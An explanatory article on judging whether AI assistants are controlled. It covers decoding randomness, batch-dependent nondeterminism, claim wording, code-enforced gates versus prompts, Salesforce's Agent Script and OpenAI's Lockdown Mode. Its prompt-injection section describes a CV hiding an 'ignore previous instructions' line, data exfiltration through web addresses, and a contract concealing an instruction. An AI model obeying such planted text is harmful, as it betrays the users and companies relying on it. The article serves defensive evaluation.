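# How to evaluate a company's claim that its AI product is controlled

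## What "deterministic" means when the product contains a language model

An AI assistant is software that answers questions or carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. It is built around a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment according to probabilities it has learned. Companies use assistants to handle refunds, job applications and customer questions, and many say their assistants follow set rules. These claims are hard to judge from outside because the language model works by probability and much of the software around it does not.

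Companies often base a claim of control on the word "deterministic". A process is deterministic if it always gives the same result for the same input. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage Salesforce's platform for building assistants, Agentforce, write in their guide to it that reliability "typically means providing the same result for the same input", and that language models are "non-deterministic by nature". Their strongest remedy is a script that puts the model "between layers of guaranteed execution". Their views of reliability and of language models both need qualifying, because a product that repeats itself exactly can still break its own rules, and engineers can make a language model repeat itself exactly.

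### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Another piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

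Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a small case. A support assistant has read a message about a refund and has four possible next steps, each of which counts as a single token for simplicity. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The probability of option i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) ÷ the sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all options j

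where z is the score and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. The same four scores give these results:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

In ordinary use the decoder samples, which means it draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to look up a token. At temperature 1, any number below 0.637 gives the order lookup and any number above about 0.981 gives the denial. If the shop's rule is that the assistant must never deny a request before checking the order, the assistant breaks it in about one in fifty such messages. At temperature 0.5 it still breaks it in roughly eight in ten thousand.

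The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software usually treats that setting as a special case and uses greedy decoding, which means the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. In the example, greedy decoding never produces the denial for this message, but a different message produces different scores, and the denial may then have the highest one.

Sampling can be repeatable too. The pseudo-random numbers come from an algorithm that always produces the same series from the same starting value, or seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same weights, text, settings and random series will write the same answer, token by token, provided the arithmetic also matches. A company could therefore fix the seed and correctly call its assistant deterministic. But a customer whose message happened to draw a number above 0.981 would then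 get the denial on every attempt.

Claims about temperature are among the easier ones to check because some model developers no longer let customers change the setting. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error if a customer sets the temperature to anything but the default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers quote a similar error from a GPT-5 model that accepted only the default value of 1. A company that says it set the temperature to zero on Opus 4.8 is claiming to use an option that Anthropic does not offer.

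In a conversation, one different token may change only a phrase. In an assistant that takes actions, it can change what the assistant does, because software executes the model's output. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects records marked "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another, so two nearly identical queries return different records.

### The parts around the model

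A company has several places in which to put a rule:

- **Training** adjusts the model's numerical weights so that some answers, including refusals, become more likely.
- **The system prompt** is the standing set of instructions that the company gives the model ahead of the user's messages.
- **Classifiers** are models that sort messages or actions into allowed and not allowed, with misses and false alarms that a tester can count.
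- **Tools** are functions, such as an order lookup or a refund, that run when the model writes a request for them.
- **Permissions** limit the data and actions that a tool, or the account behind it, can reach.
- **Ordinary code** connects all of this, reads the model's output and applies fixed checks, among them gates, which keep an action unavailable until a stated condition is true.

Training, the system prompt and classifiers all take effect through a model, so they are probabilistic safeguards, which work some percentage of the time. Permissions and ordinary code apply conditions that a programmer wrote. "Deterministic" may therefore describe one component accurately but not the assistant as a whole, and companies often don't specify which they mean.

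The components also affect one another. Claude Fable 5.2 runs with safety classifiers that decline some requests, and Anthropic lets developers automatically send declined requests to an older model. Two customers with similar questions may then receive answers from different models if a classifier declines only one of the requests.

### Repeatability, enforcement and compliance

The words "deterministic" and "controlled" can refer to three separate properties. Repeatability means the same input gives the same output. Enforcement means code applies a rule whatever the model writes. Compliance means the outcome follows that rule.

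Suppose a shop promises that its assistant will never refund a customer more than €100 without a person's approval. It could build the assistant in any of these ways:

| Version of the assistant | Repeatable? | Does code enforce the promise? | Does the outcome comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is in the system prompt and output is perfectly repeatable. One customer's message produces a €150 refund every time. | Yes | No | No |
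| The limit is in the system prompt and the decoder samples. Wording varies, and no refund has yet passed €100. | No | No | So far |
| The decoder samples, and payment code adds up each customer's refunds and stops at €100. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The decoder samples, and payment code checks each refund separately. A customer receives €60 twice. | No | Only for single refunds | No |

The assistant that pays €150 every time meets the definition of "deterministic". It would also count as reliable under Kharrat and van Leuken's definition, which is a good reason to reject that definition. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency and rule compliance separately. Its consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An assistant that succeeds on every run or fails on every run scores 1, while one that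 succeeds half the time scores 0, the lowest possible score.

If the payment code adds up each customer's refunds and caps the total at €100, the limit holds however the model words its refusals. But the code controls only payments. The model can still tell a customer that €150 is on the way, so if the shop's promise also covers what the assistant says, the code enforces only part of that promise.

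The two €60 refunds show a different problem. The code did what its programmer intended every time, but the shop's promise covered more than the code did. Running the code again won't reveal this, so someone has to compare the condition in the code with the wording of the promise.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

A language model often gives different answers to the same question even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Google Cloud's *content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic" and adds that a small amount of variation is still possible.

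Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. This rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. Adding from left to right gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. In the same article, adding one list of eight numbers in different orders gives 102 different results.

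Rounding explains how two totals can differ, but something must also change the order of addition between runs. Horace He, who wrote the article with colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a common explanation for this change is mostly wrong for language models. According to that explanation, the order changes because the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. He points out that multiplying the same matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

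He explains that servers process many users' requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the order in which the GPU's routines add numbers depends partly on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore change with how many other people are using the service. He notes that the server itself may still count as deterministic, since an identical set of requests from all users would produce identical answers. But it isn't deterministic for any one user, because other people's requests aren't part of that user's input. A company's claim of determinism is therefore incomplete unless it says what counts as the input.

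He tested this in 2025 on Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights. He gave it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He then replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

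The experiment shows that temperature zero does not guarantee repeatability, but that engineers can achieve repeatability if they accept slower processing. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, while the repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some improvement. The experiment provides no evidence about compliance. The first difference between the answers was harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but the repaired system would also have produced 1,000 identical answers if the birthplace had been wrong.

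Tiny rounding differences change which token a model picks only when two candidates are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top-ranked tokens when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19%). All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were closest, and repeating the one-at-a-time run changed none. Higher numerical precision also removed the changes, but it about doubled the memory and computation required.

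The same researchers found that batch size made no difference to their model's calculations with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed more than half of them. A company that tested only the longer texts would have recorded perfect determinism, and its results would have misled readers.

Companies that run their own models can now get this property largely from existing software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models on servers, builds on the Thinking Machines method. A company that rents a model over the internet depends on its supplier. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that when thousands of answers were requested from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, outputs diverged rarely, at a small number of token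 positions. Changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter responses significantly, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so an early rounding difference has more text in which to grow.

Even with perfect arithmetic, the rest of the product could vary because databases change, outside services time out, and suppliers update their models. Hydari and Iqbal advise reading "temperature zero" to mean only that the decoder is no longer sampling on purpose.

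### What perfect repeatability leaves untested

Even if a company solved all of this, so that its assistant always gave the same answer to the same input, testing a message once would only show how the assistant answers that exact message until somebody changes the product. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same to a customer, but they are different sequences of tokens, and determinism does not require the assistant to answer them similarly.

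There are too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test, and the input also includes everything said earlier in the conversation.

Rewording a task can change how well a model performs it. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks in their original wording and in five paraphrases with the same meaning, setting the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. The drop in performance varied substantially between models. The researchers found this sensitivity to phrasing surprising because most of the models handled technical faults, such as failed tool calls, well.

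People can check ordinary code because they can read its rules, which has little to do with whether its output is repeatable. A programmer who reads the line that compares a customer's total refunds with €100 can see that it covers every amount, including amounts nobody has tried. A language model contains no comparable line to read. An outsider can only sample its behavior, and asking the same question a thousand times tests only how it handles that question.

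### Prompt injection

Some inputs come from people who want the rule to fail. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the assistant reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The attack works if the model follows that line instead of treating it as part of the CV to be scored.

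In a similar attack, SQL injection, attackers type database commands into a website's form fields. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions and "there is only ever 'next token'". The model receives the company's system prompt, the user's question and the stranger's CV as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next.

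Developers can mark outside material as data, try to detect attacks, or train the model to prioritize the company's instructions. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and he recommends relying more on safeguards outside the model.

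Making the model deterministic would not help the recruiter. The hidden line is part of the input, so a deterministic system that approved a CV once because of that line would approve the same CV every time, and the candidate could pass the wording on to others.

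## Turning the company's statement into a claim that a test could refute

Suppose the company behind the recruitment system had advertised it as built to resist manipulation. If the system then approved a CV because of a hidden instruction, that would not make the advertisement false, since the company may have tried to build a resistant system and failed. The same approval would refute an advertisement that the system never obeys instructions in a CV. An observer therefore has to establish whether the company was describing its aim or what the system does before looking for evidence against the statement.

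Many sentences in company documents make no claim that an outsider can test. For *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used software to extract 178 sentences that might be safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. System cards are documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safety behavior. Three researchers read every sentence and rejected 122 under rules that excluded future plans, advice to users and descriptions of test methods. Of the 56 safety claims that remained, an outsider could check only 29 by sending the model messages. Most of the others concerned internal behavior or a testing process that outsiders could not repeat.

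### Five kinds of statement

| Kind and typical wording | What the company asserts | What it leaves open | What single observation would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: "it can refuse" | The assistant has refused at least once | How often it refuses | Proof that someone faked the demonstration |
| Design statement: "it is built to refuse" | The company worked toward refusal | Whether the work succeeded | A document or code showing that the company built something else |
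| Rate: "fewer than 1 in 100,000" | Failures are rarer than the figure | What the company counted, and among whom | A test result with far more failures than the figure allows |
| Guarantee: "every single time" | There are no exceptions | Which situations the guarantee covers | One exception in a situation it covers |
| No known incidents | The company has learned of no failure | How hard the company looked | A report of a failure that reached the company before it made the statement |

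A claim that a product can do something is almost impossible to refute. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it believes ChatGPT "can provide a supportive space". One good conversation would make that true, however many bad ones there were. OpenAI could fairly answer that the same article also gives failure figures, and an observer should examine those.

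A statement about what a product is designed to do is easier to test when it names a mechanism. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. One restriction is "designed to prevent" data theft through browsing. A successful theft would not refute that, because the restriction could still have been designed to prevent it. But OpenAI also writes that the setting "deterministically disables" certain tools, and a single run of one of those tools with the setting on would refute that. A likely defense of "designed to" is that nobody can foresee every attack, so stronger wording would be untrue. That is a good reason for the wording, but users still don't learn how often the design fails.

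When a company claims a failure rate, one failure usually proves little. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, advertised fewer than one severe error in 100,000, and a single severe error is compatible with that. But a single severe error in a small sample would be strong evidence against the claim. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a tester who drew 100 cases at random from ordinary use would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one.

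A guarantee is the easiest claim to refute if the observer knows what it covers. Salesforce's *Agent Script* says the company's scripting language makes critical workflows follow "the exact same steps every single time". A single run that skipped a step would refute this, but a wrong result would not if the run followed every step. Salesforce would respond that the guarantee covers only the steps a customer has scripted. In *Why LLMs need script to scale*, the company concedes that AI assistants can occasionally give a wrong answer.

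A company that keeps no records can truthfully report no known incidents. It may reply that thousands of customers would have complained. That is reasonable evidence about failures that hurt customers, but poor evidence about excessive refunds, because few people complain about receiving too much money. When Moshood and colleagues search for evidence against a claim and find none, they label it "no counterexample observed" rather than "verified". They also report that they tried 1,836 reworded prompts, so readers can judge how hard they looked, and a company could do the same.

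### A claim sheet for the refund promise

In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that a reliability claim means little until it specifies the users, conditions and failures it covers. His example is a customer-support assistant that answers billing questions. The company would accept one version of the assistant for one population of customers only if the upper confidence bound on serious failures was below 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations. The threshold is hypothetical, but two testers given this claim would know roughly what to count.

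The sheet below is for an invented online shop, which advertises that its assistant never refunds more than $200 without a person's approval. Zhao leaves attacks to a separate security argument, but an outside observer can't do so as easily, because a reader will take "never" to cover dishonest customers too. The sheet therefore adds a field for hostile use.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| The rule | Refunds on one order may not total more than $200 unless an employee has approved the higher amount |
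| What counts as breaking it | The shop pays a refund that takes the order's total above $200, with no earlier approval on record |
| Unit counted | One conversation, from the customer's first message to a refund, a refusal, a handover to an employee or 24 hours of silence |
| Users and inputs | Customers of the US shop who ask in English or Spanish for a refund on an order worth more than $200 |
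| Ordinary or hostile use | Both, with a separate result for each |
| Surfaces and settings | Chat on the website and in the phone app, with the shop's everyday settings; not email |
| Version and date | The model, system prompt and payment code in use on December 1, 2026 |
| Severity | Serious if the excess is above $50, otherwise minor. False promises of a refund go on a separate sheet |

The advertisement leaves most of this unspecified. The shop could say that it meant $200 per payment, or that it never had hostile customers in mind. Such objections are better raised before the test, so the observer should send the shop the completed sheet and record any it makes. If the shop will defend only the limit on single payments, the observer can test that narrower claim and report that the shop would not defend the broader one.

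Testers can disagree about which answers count as failures even when they are looking at the same ones. When Moshood and colleagues reworded harmful requests that the models had refused, automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model now seemed to comply. People checked every case and confirmed 19 in which the request still meant the same thing and the model had really complied. In the others, one of those conditions was not met or the reviewers could not confirm both. The gap between two models can also depend on whether gibberish counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model to the same 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14%.

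The choice of population can make a rate look small. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI did disclose the problem. It attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions, and it reports moderate bias on emotionally charged ones.

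You can't tell from a product's name which surfaces and settings a claim covers. For example, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, the setting does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding assistant, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat.

Versions of a product can differ as much as separate products do, so a claim about "ChatGPT" may be true of one version and false of the next. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of August 15, 2025 with the update of October 3. On a deliberately hard test involving signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. On a test about extremism, it fell from 93.3% to 92.5%.

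### How the unit and the users change the verdict

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 ordinary conversations with the shop's assistant and 200 in which people try to get more than they are owed. Each conversation contains ten responses. The results, also invented, are these:

| What the tester counts | Ordinary use | Hostile use |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that, judged alone, refund more than $200 | 0 of 10,000 | 8 of 2,000 (0.4%) |
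| Conversations in which refunds on the order pass $200 | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

In the 12 ordinary conversations, the assistant split the refund into smaller payments, such as $120 and $110, each of which passes if a tester judges every response separately. The word "never" is accurate only if the tester counts single responses and excludes hostile users.

Suppose the shop then weakens its claim to say that the assistant breaks the rule less than 1% of the time. Ignoring sampling error, both results for responses support the new claim, but both results for conversations contradict it. Even if the tester counted each of the 12 ordinary breaches against the response that completed it, the rate would be 0.12% of responses, a tenth of the rate for conversations.

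The same effect appears in published figures. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users' distress rather than the assistant's mistakes, but the sevenfold difference comes from the unit alone. The assistant may also fail more often in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows, so a test of first responses would miss some failures.

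Hostile use can change a result even more. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models assigned one purpose would refuse unrelated requests. On average, the models failed to refuse 12.24% of direct requests and 70.72% of disguised ones. A company that tested only direct requests could honestly report the first figure and defend it by saying that most customers have no reason to disguise their requests.

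That defense works for a rate limited to ordinary use, so the two results need to be reported separately. Combined, the shop's results give 42 breaches in 1,200 conversations, or 3.5%, but that number depends on the tester's decision to run 200 hostile conversations. Zhao makes a related distinction between tests that hunt for faults and tests that estimate how often users will meet them. He cites an older study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused trouble roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Ordinary users could ignore such a fault, but a thief who learned how to trigger it could exploit it immediately, and one such theft would refute a guarantee that covers hostile use.

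### Slides in wording

Companies, journalists and testers often replace a modest claim with a stronger one without new evidence. A heading may be enough to change "can" to "does". *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, which Damien Charlotin wrote for LLRX, compares legal technology companies' past and present marketing about hallucinations, which are false statements or invented sources in a model's output. Until mid-2024, vLex used the heading "Safeguarding against hallucination" for its research assistant, Vincent, while the text underneath stated only that Vincent "can safeguard" against them. The company would probably reply that the sentence was accurate and that lawyers check their sources anyway, but a reader who saw only the heading would have expected more than the text supported.

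LexisNexis made a claim about one feature that could be taken to cover the whole product. In 2024 it advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations in its assistant, Lexis+ AI. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, which summarizes a Stanford test of such products, criticized providers for neither giving hard evidence for their claims nor precisely defining "hallucination". LexisNexis' *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses* replied that "our promise to you is not perfection" and that the promise covered only the linked citations. This is consistent with the original wording, but a link to a real case doesn't show that the case supports the sentence beside it. Charlotin describes a lawyer who cited the company's assurance in court and still had to pay a $3,500 fine. LexisNexis has since changed "hallucination-free" to "trustworthy" in the article's title. Salesforce similarly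 goes from describing scripted workflows to claiming "full control over agent actions".

Saying that a product "prevents" errors guarantees there will be none, while saying that it "reduces" them claims only a lower rate. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, previewed its Automated Reasoning checks in December 2024, it wrote that they would help customers "prevent factual errors". At the release, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) used the softer "can help prevent". Yet AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) combined "up to 99% accuracy" with "mathematically rigorous guarantees". Any result of 99% or lower is compatible with "up to 99%". AWS would probably reply that the guarantee covers the logical check, while the percentage also reflects errors in translating ordinary language into logic.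 But a customer who needs a correct answer depends on both steps.

Press reports sometimes make a stronger claim than the company does, so an observer should work from the company's own wording. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* uses the word "block", but OpenAI states that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". Some suppliers are blunt about the limits. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026), Mick McNeil, who runs Deliverance AI, says that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection.

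Companies also extend results from a test set to live use. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, and according to the Federal Register (2025) it claimed this for all types of text. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing and that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general material. Even if a company's figure is correct for the texts it tested, it justifies a claim only about those texts.

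The mistake can also count against a company. OpenAI's updated model scored 92.6% on the mental-health test, but OpenAI chose cases that its earlier models handled badly, so the score does not mean that the model mishandles 7.4% of such conversations in live use. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, when discussing a standard test of bias in question answering, that the model's habit of abstaining does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Moshood and colleagues treated this as a claim about the model in general and refuted it with a reworded request that made the model list ethnic slurs in all five runs. The failure was real, but Anthropic could fairly reply that its sentence described the results of one test.

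## Finding which rules are enforced by code

A completed claim sheet shows what would break the rule, but not which part of the product prevents that. The shop could set its $200 refund limit in the system prompt or in its payment software, and the assistant's replies would ordinarily look the same.

Whether code enforces a rule matters most when someone is trying to break it. In his NCSC article, David C argues that an attacker can coerce a language model into using any tool it has, so designers should imagine the attacker operating those tools directly. He wants them to concentrate on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system". He also passes on a design rule from two other engineers that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that followed this rule could do no more while reading a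 stranger's email than the stranger could.

David C wrote this for designers, but an observer can turn it into a test. Code enforces a rule if the rule would hold even if the model wrote the worst output it could.

### Tracing one rule from message to action

To apply the test, follow the rule from the user's message to the action that could break it, and mark every step that a model decides. For the invented shop's refund limit, the trace might look like this:

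| Step | Decided by | Worst thing the model could write |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant works out what the customer wants | Model | A request for a gift voucher instead of a refund |
| 2. It looks up the order | Model picks the order number, code fetches the record | The number of a different order |
| 3. It requests a refund | Model | An amount of $5,000 |
| 4. The payment software adds up all refunds on that order and compares the total with $200 | Code | Nothing that changes the sum |
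| 5. Above $200, the software looks for an employee's approval | Code | A false approval, if the model can write to that record |
| 6. The software pays or refuses | Code | Nothing |
| 7. The assistant tells the customer the result | Model | A promise of money that the software refused to pay |

The request for $5,000 does no harm, because the payment software blocks it. The wrong order number is more serious, because the code applies the limit to whichever order number the model supplies. A customer could collect $150 under the right number and another $150 for the same goods under a different one.

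The steps in code then need some questions of their own:

1. Who sets the gate's condition? A gate that opens when "approved" is true gives no protection if the model can write "true".
2. Which paths avoid the gate? If the voucher tool can send out $500 of credit, the customer doesn't need a refund.
3. Does the gate fail open or closed? When the payment software cannot reach the list of earlier refunds, it can refuse to pay (fail closed) or count them as zero and pay (fail open).
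4. What does the gate not cover? The payment software has no effect on what the assistant promises in step 7.
5. Who can switch it off, and would anyone else notice?

Readers can answer some of these questions from public documents. But when a company builds its assistant on another company's platform, the platform's documents show only what the company could have built. A bank whose platform offers gates may not have used one for transfers.

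### Salesforce's Agentforce

Salesforce promises that Agent Script, the scripting language for its Agentforce platform, will produce identical steps every time, "eliminate the inherent randomness" of language models, and ensure that business policies are "strictly enforced". The company's guide for software architects is more useful for evaluating these promises because it shows their limits.

A script can contain logic, which runs as code, and prompts, which the model interprets. Salesforce tells architects that a prompt instructing the model to "always run" an action is only "a suggestion". Its software turns the script into a graph of steps, and a program called the Atlas Reasoning Engine works through the graph, calling the model when it reaches a prompt.

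The guide's main example is a bank transfer. The script keeps a variable named validation_passed, which starts as false. Code checks that the customer has given a source account, a destination account and an amount above zero. It then checks the amount against the transfer limit and fetches the account balance to confirm that it covers the transfer. If any check fails, the variable stays false. The engine adds the transfer action to the model's list of tools only when the variable is true, so until then the model cannot call it, however persuasive the customer is. The action is unavailable by default and code sets the condition for making it available, which are good answers to two of the questions above.

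The model still has plenty to do. Salesforce lists eight points at which the platform calls it:

- choosing which part of the assistant, or "subagent", should handle a message, unless the match is unambiguous
- deciding what action to take next
- writing the reply
- checking that the reply agrees with the retrieved data
- simulating actions while a developer previews the assistant
- producing output in a required format
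- adapting text to a language or region
- writing progress messages

The bank's rule depends most on which subagent the model chooses. If the model sends a request to another subagent that has its own transfer action and no gate, the script never runs. The promise of "the exact same steps" therefore holds only after the customer reaches the right workflow.

Another weakness is that the checks can pass when the values they use are wrong. The guide stresses that the transfer action takes its accounts and amount from stored variables, so the model does not assemble them from the conversation at the last moment. But when a customer writes "send fifty to my sister", some component has to turn that into an account number and an amount before the script stores them. If a model does this and stores 500 instead of 50, every check will still pass as long as 500 is within the limit and the balance.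 An observer should ask the bank which component fills those variables, and whether the customer confirms the stored values before the money moves.

Like payment code that checks each refund separately, the limit applies to one transfer at a time and doesn't cap the total. When a customer asks to transfer too much, the model offers three options, including splitting the sum into several transfers. If the bank had promised a daily limit, the model would be telling customers how to bypass it.

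Salesforce also warns architects never to let the model set the variable that opens a gate, because this brings back the variability the gate was meant to remove. A company could ignore this advice and still truthfully say that its assistant has a gate. The platform does not hide an action after the model has used it, so the model may call it repeatedly while the gate's condition stays true. At a bank, this could cause a duplicate payment. Salesforce recommends that the script close the gate after the first use.

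The guide documents one case in which checks written in code do not run. Each subagent has a block called before_reasoning, which runs before the model sees anything, and one called after_reasoning, which runs after the model has responded. Salesforce describes after_reasoning as "the guardrail layer", where architects should enforce business rules. But if a developer gives an action the setting "is_displayable: True", the platform leaves the subagent as soon as the model decides to show that action's output, and after_reasoning never runs. Salesforce calls this known behavior and tells architects to move essential logic into the next subagent's before_reasoning block. That ensures the logic runs, but like any check that runs after an action, it runs too late to prevent a payment.

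The advertisement can still be true of a well-built script, but "built with Agent Script" does little to show that it is. The script is readable text, so a bank that wants to support its claim could show a reviewer the condition on the transfer action, every line that changes the variable, and any check in after_reasoning.

### Why Salesforce moved towards fixed rules

In the earlier version of Agentforce, the model chose every action during the conversation, and nothing guaranteed the order of the steps. Salesforce introduced Agent Script in October 2025 to add "the certainty of structured business logic" (Salesforce, 2025), and made the new version generally available in February 2026. Salesforce engineer ben Izzy writes in *Agentforce's Agent Script* that early versions relied heavily on prompts of the form "do X, then Y, then Z". He found these adequate for general reasoning but hard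 to trust where they controlled authentication, permissions or other security boundaries.

The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* gives a less favorable account, which summarizes a report by The Information. Sanjna Parulekar, a marketing executive at Salesforce, said confidence in the models had fallen over the previous year and blamed their randomness and their failure to follow some instructions. The company had also struggled with "drift", in which an assistant strays from its purpose when users ask distracting questions. A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was backing away from language models and said it was being more intentional about their use.

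Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, gave Morgan a longer version of the objection in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He called language models a remarkable technology and described the change as a way to gain control over how assistants carry out a process. But he also said that the models can reason less consistently as workflows become more complex, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay".

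An outsider doesn't need to settle the dispute about the company's attitude. Thattai and Parulekar largely agree that the models did not follow long sets of instructions consistently enough. Salesforce had a commercial interest in saying otherwise, so this is good evidence against relying on prompts for important rules. The older builder is still available, so a customer's assistant may run on Agentforce without any scripted steps.

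### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, is easier to trace because it mostly removes tools instead of checking how the model uses them. It addresses data theft by prompt injection. A planted instruction may get the model to collect private information from the conversation or a connected app, but the attacker still has to get that information out. One method is to have ChatGPT request a web address on the attacker's server with the stolen text written into the address, so the attacker has the text as soon as the request arrives.

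Lockdown Mode blocks that route by limiting browsing to stored copies of web pages. OpenAI writes that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" when ChatGPT browses this way. The setting also disables deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on the web. Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, cannot connect to the network, and ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis or fetch images from the web. A user or an administrator turns the setting on. The model has no part in that decision, so an injected instruction cannot make it restore live browsing.

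Connected apps are the main way around the restriction. On personal accounts, OpenAI blocks live access to outside services and actions that change something in an app when these conflict with Lockdown Mode's protections. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app, and administrators choose which apps and actions stay available. OpenAI advises them not to allow actions that change something, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. For example, if an administrator lets ChatGPT post comments on a document that outsiders can read, a planted instruction could make it publish the data there.

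If one of an employee's roles grants a capability and a Lockdown Mode role restricts it, the restriction applies until a workspace owner removes the employee from the Lockdown Mode role. However, Lockdown Mode still exempts Codex, and a switch can still turn it off for a single chat.

OpenAI promises much less about ChatGPT's answers. A planted instruction can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file, and OpenAI acknowledges that it could cause an incorrect answer. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in a contract telling ChatGPT to report no unusual terms. A customer who uploads the contract and asks about unusual terms might then be told there are none. Lockdown Mode would still have worked as described, because no data leaked.

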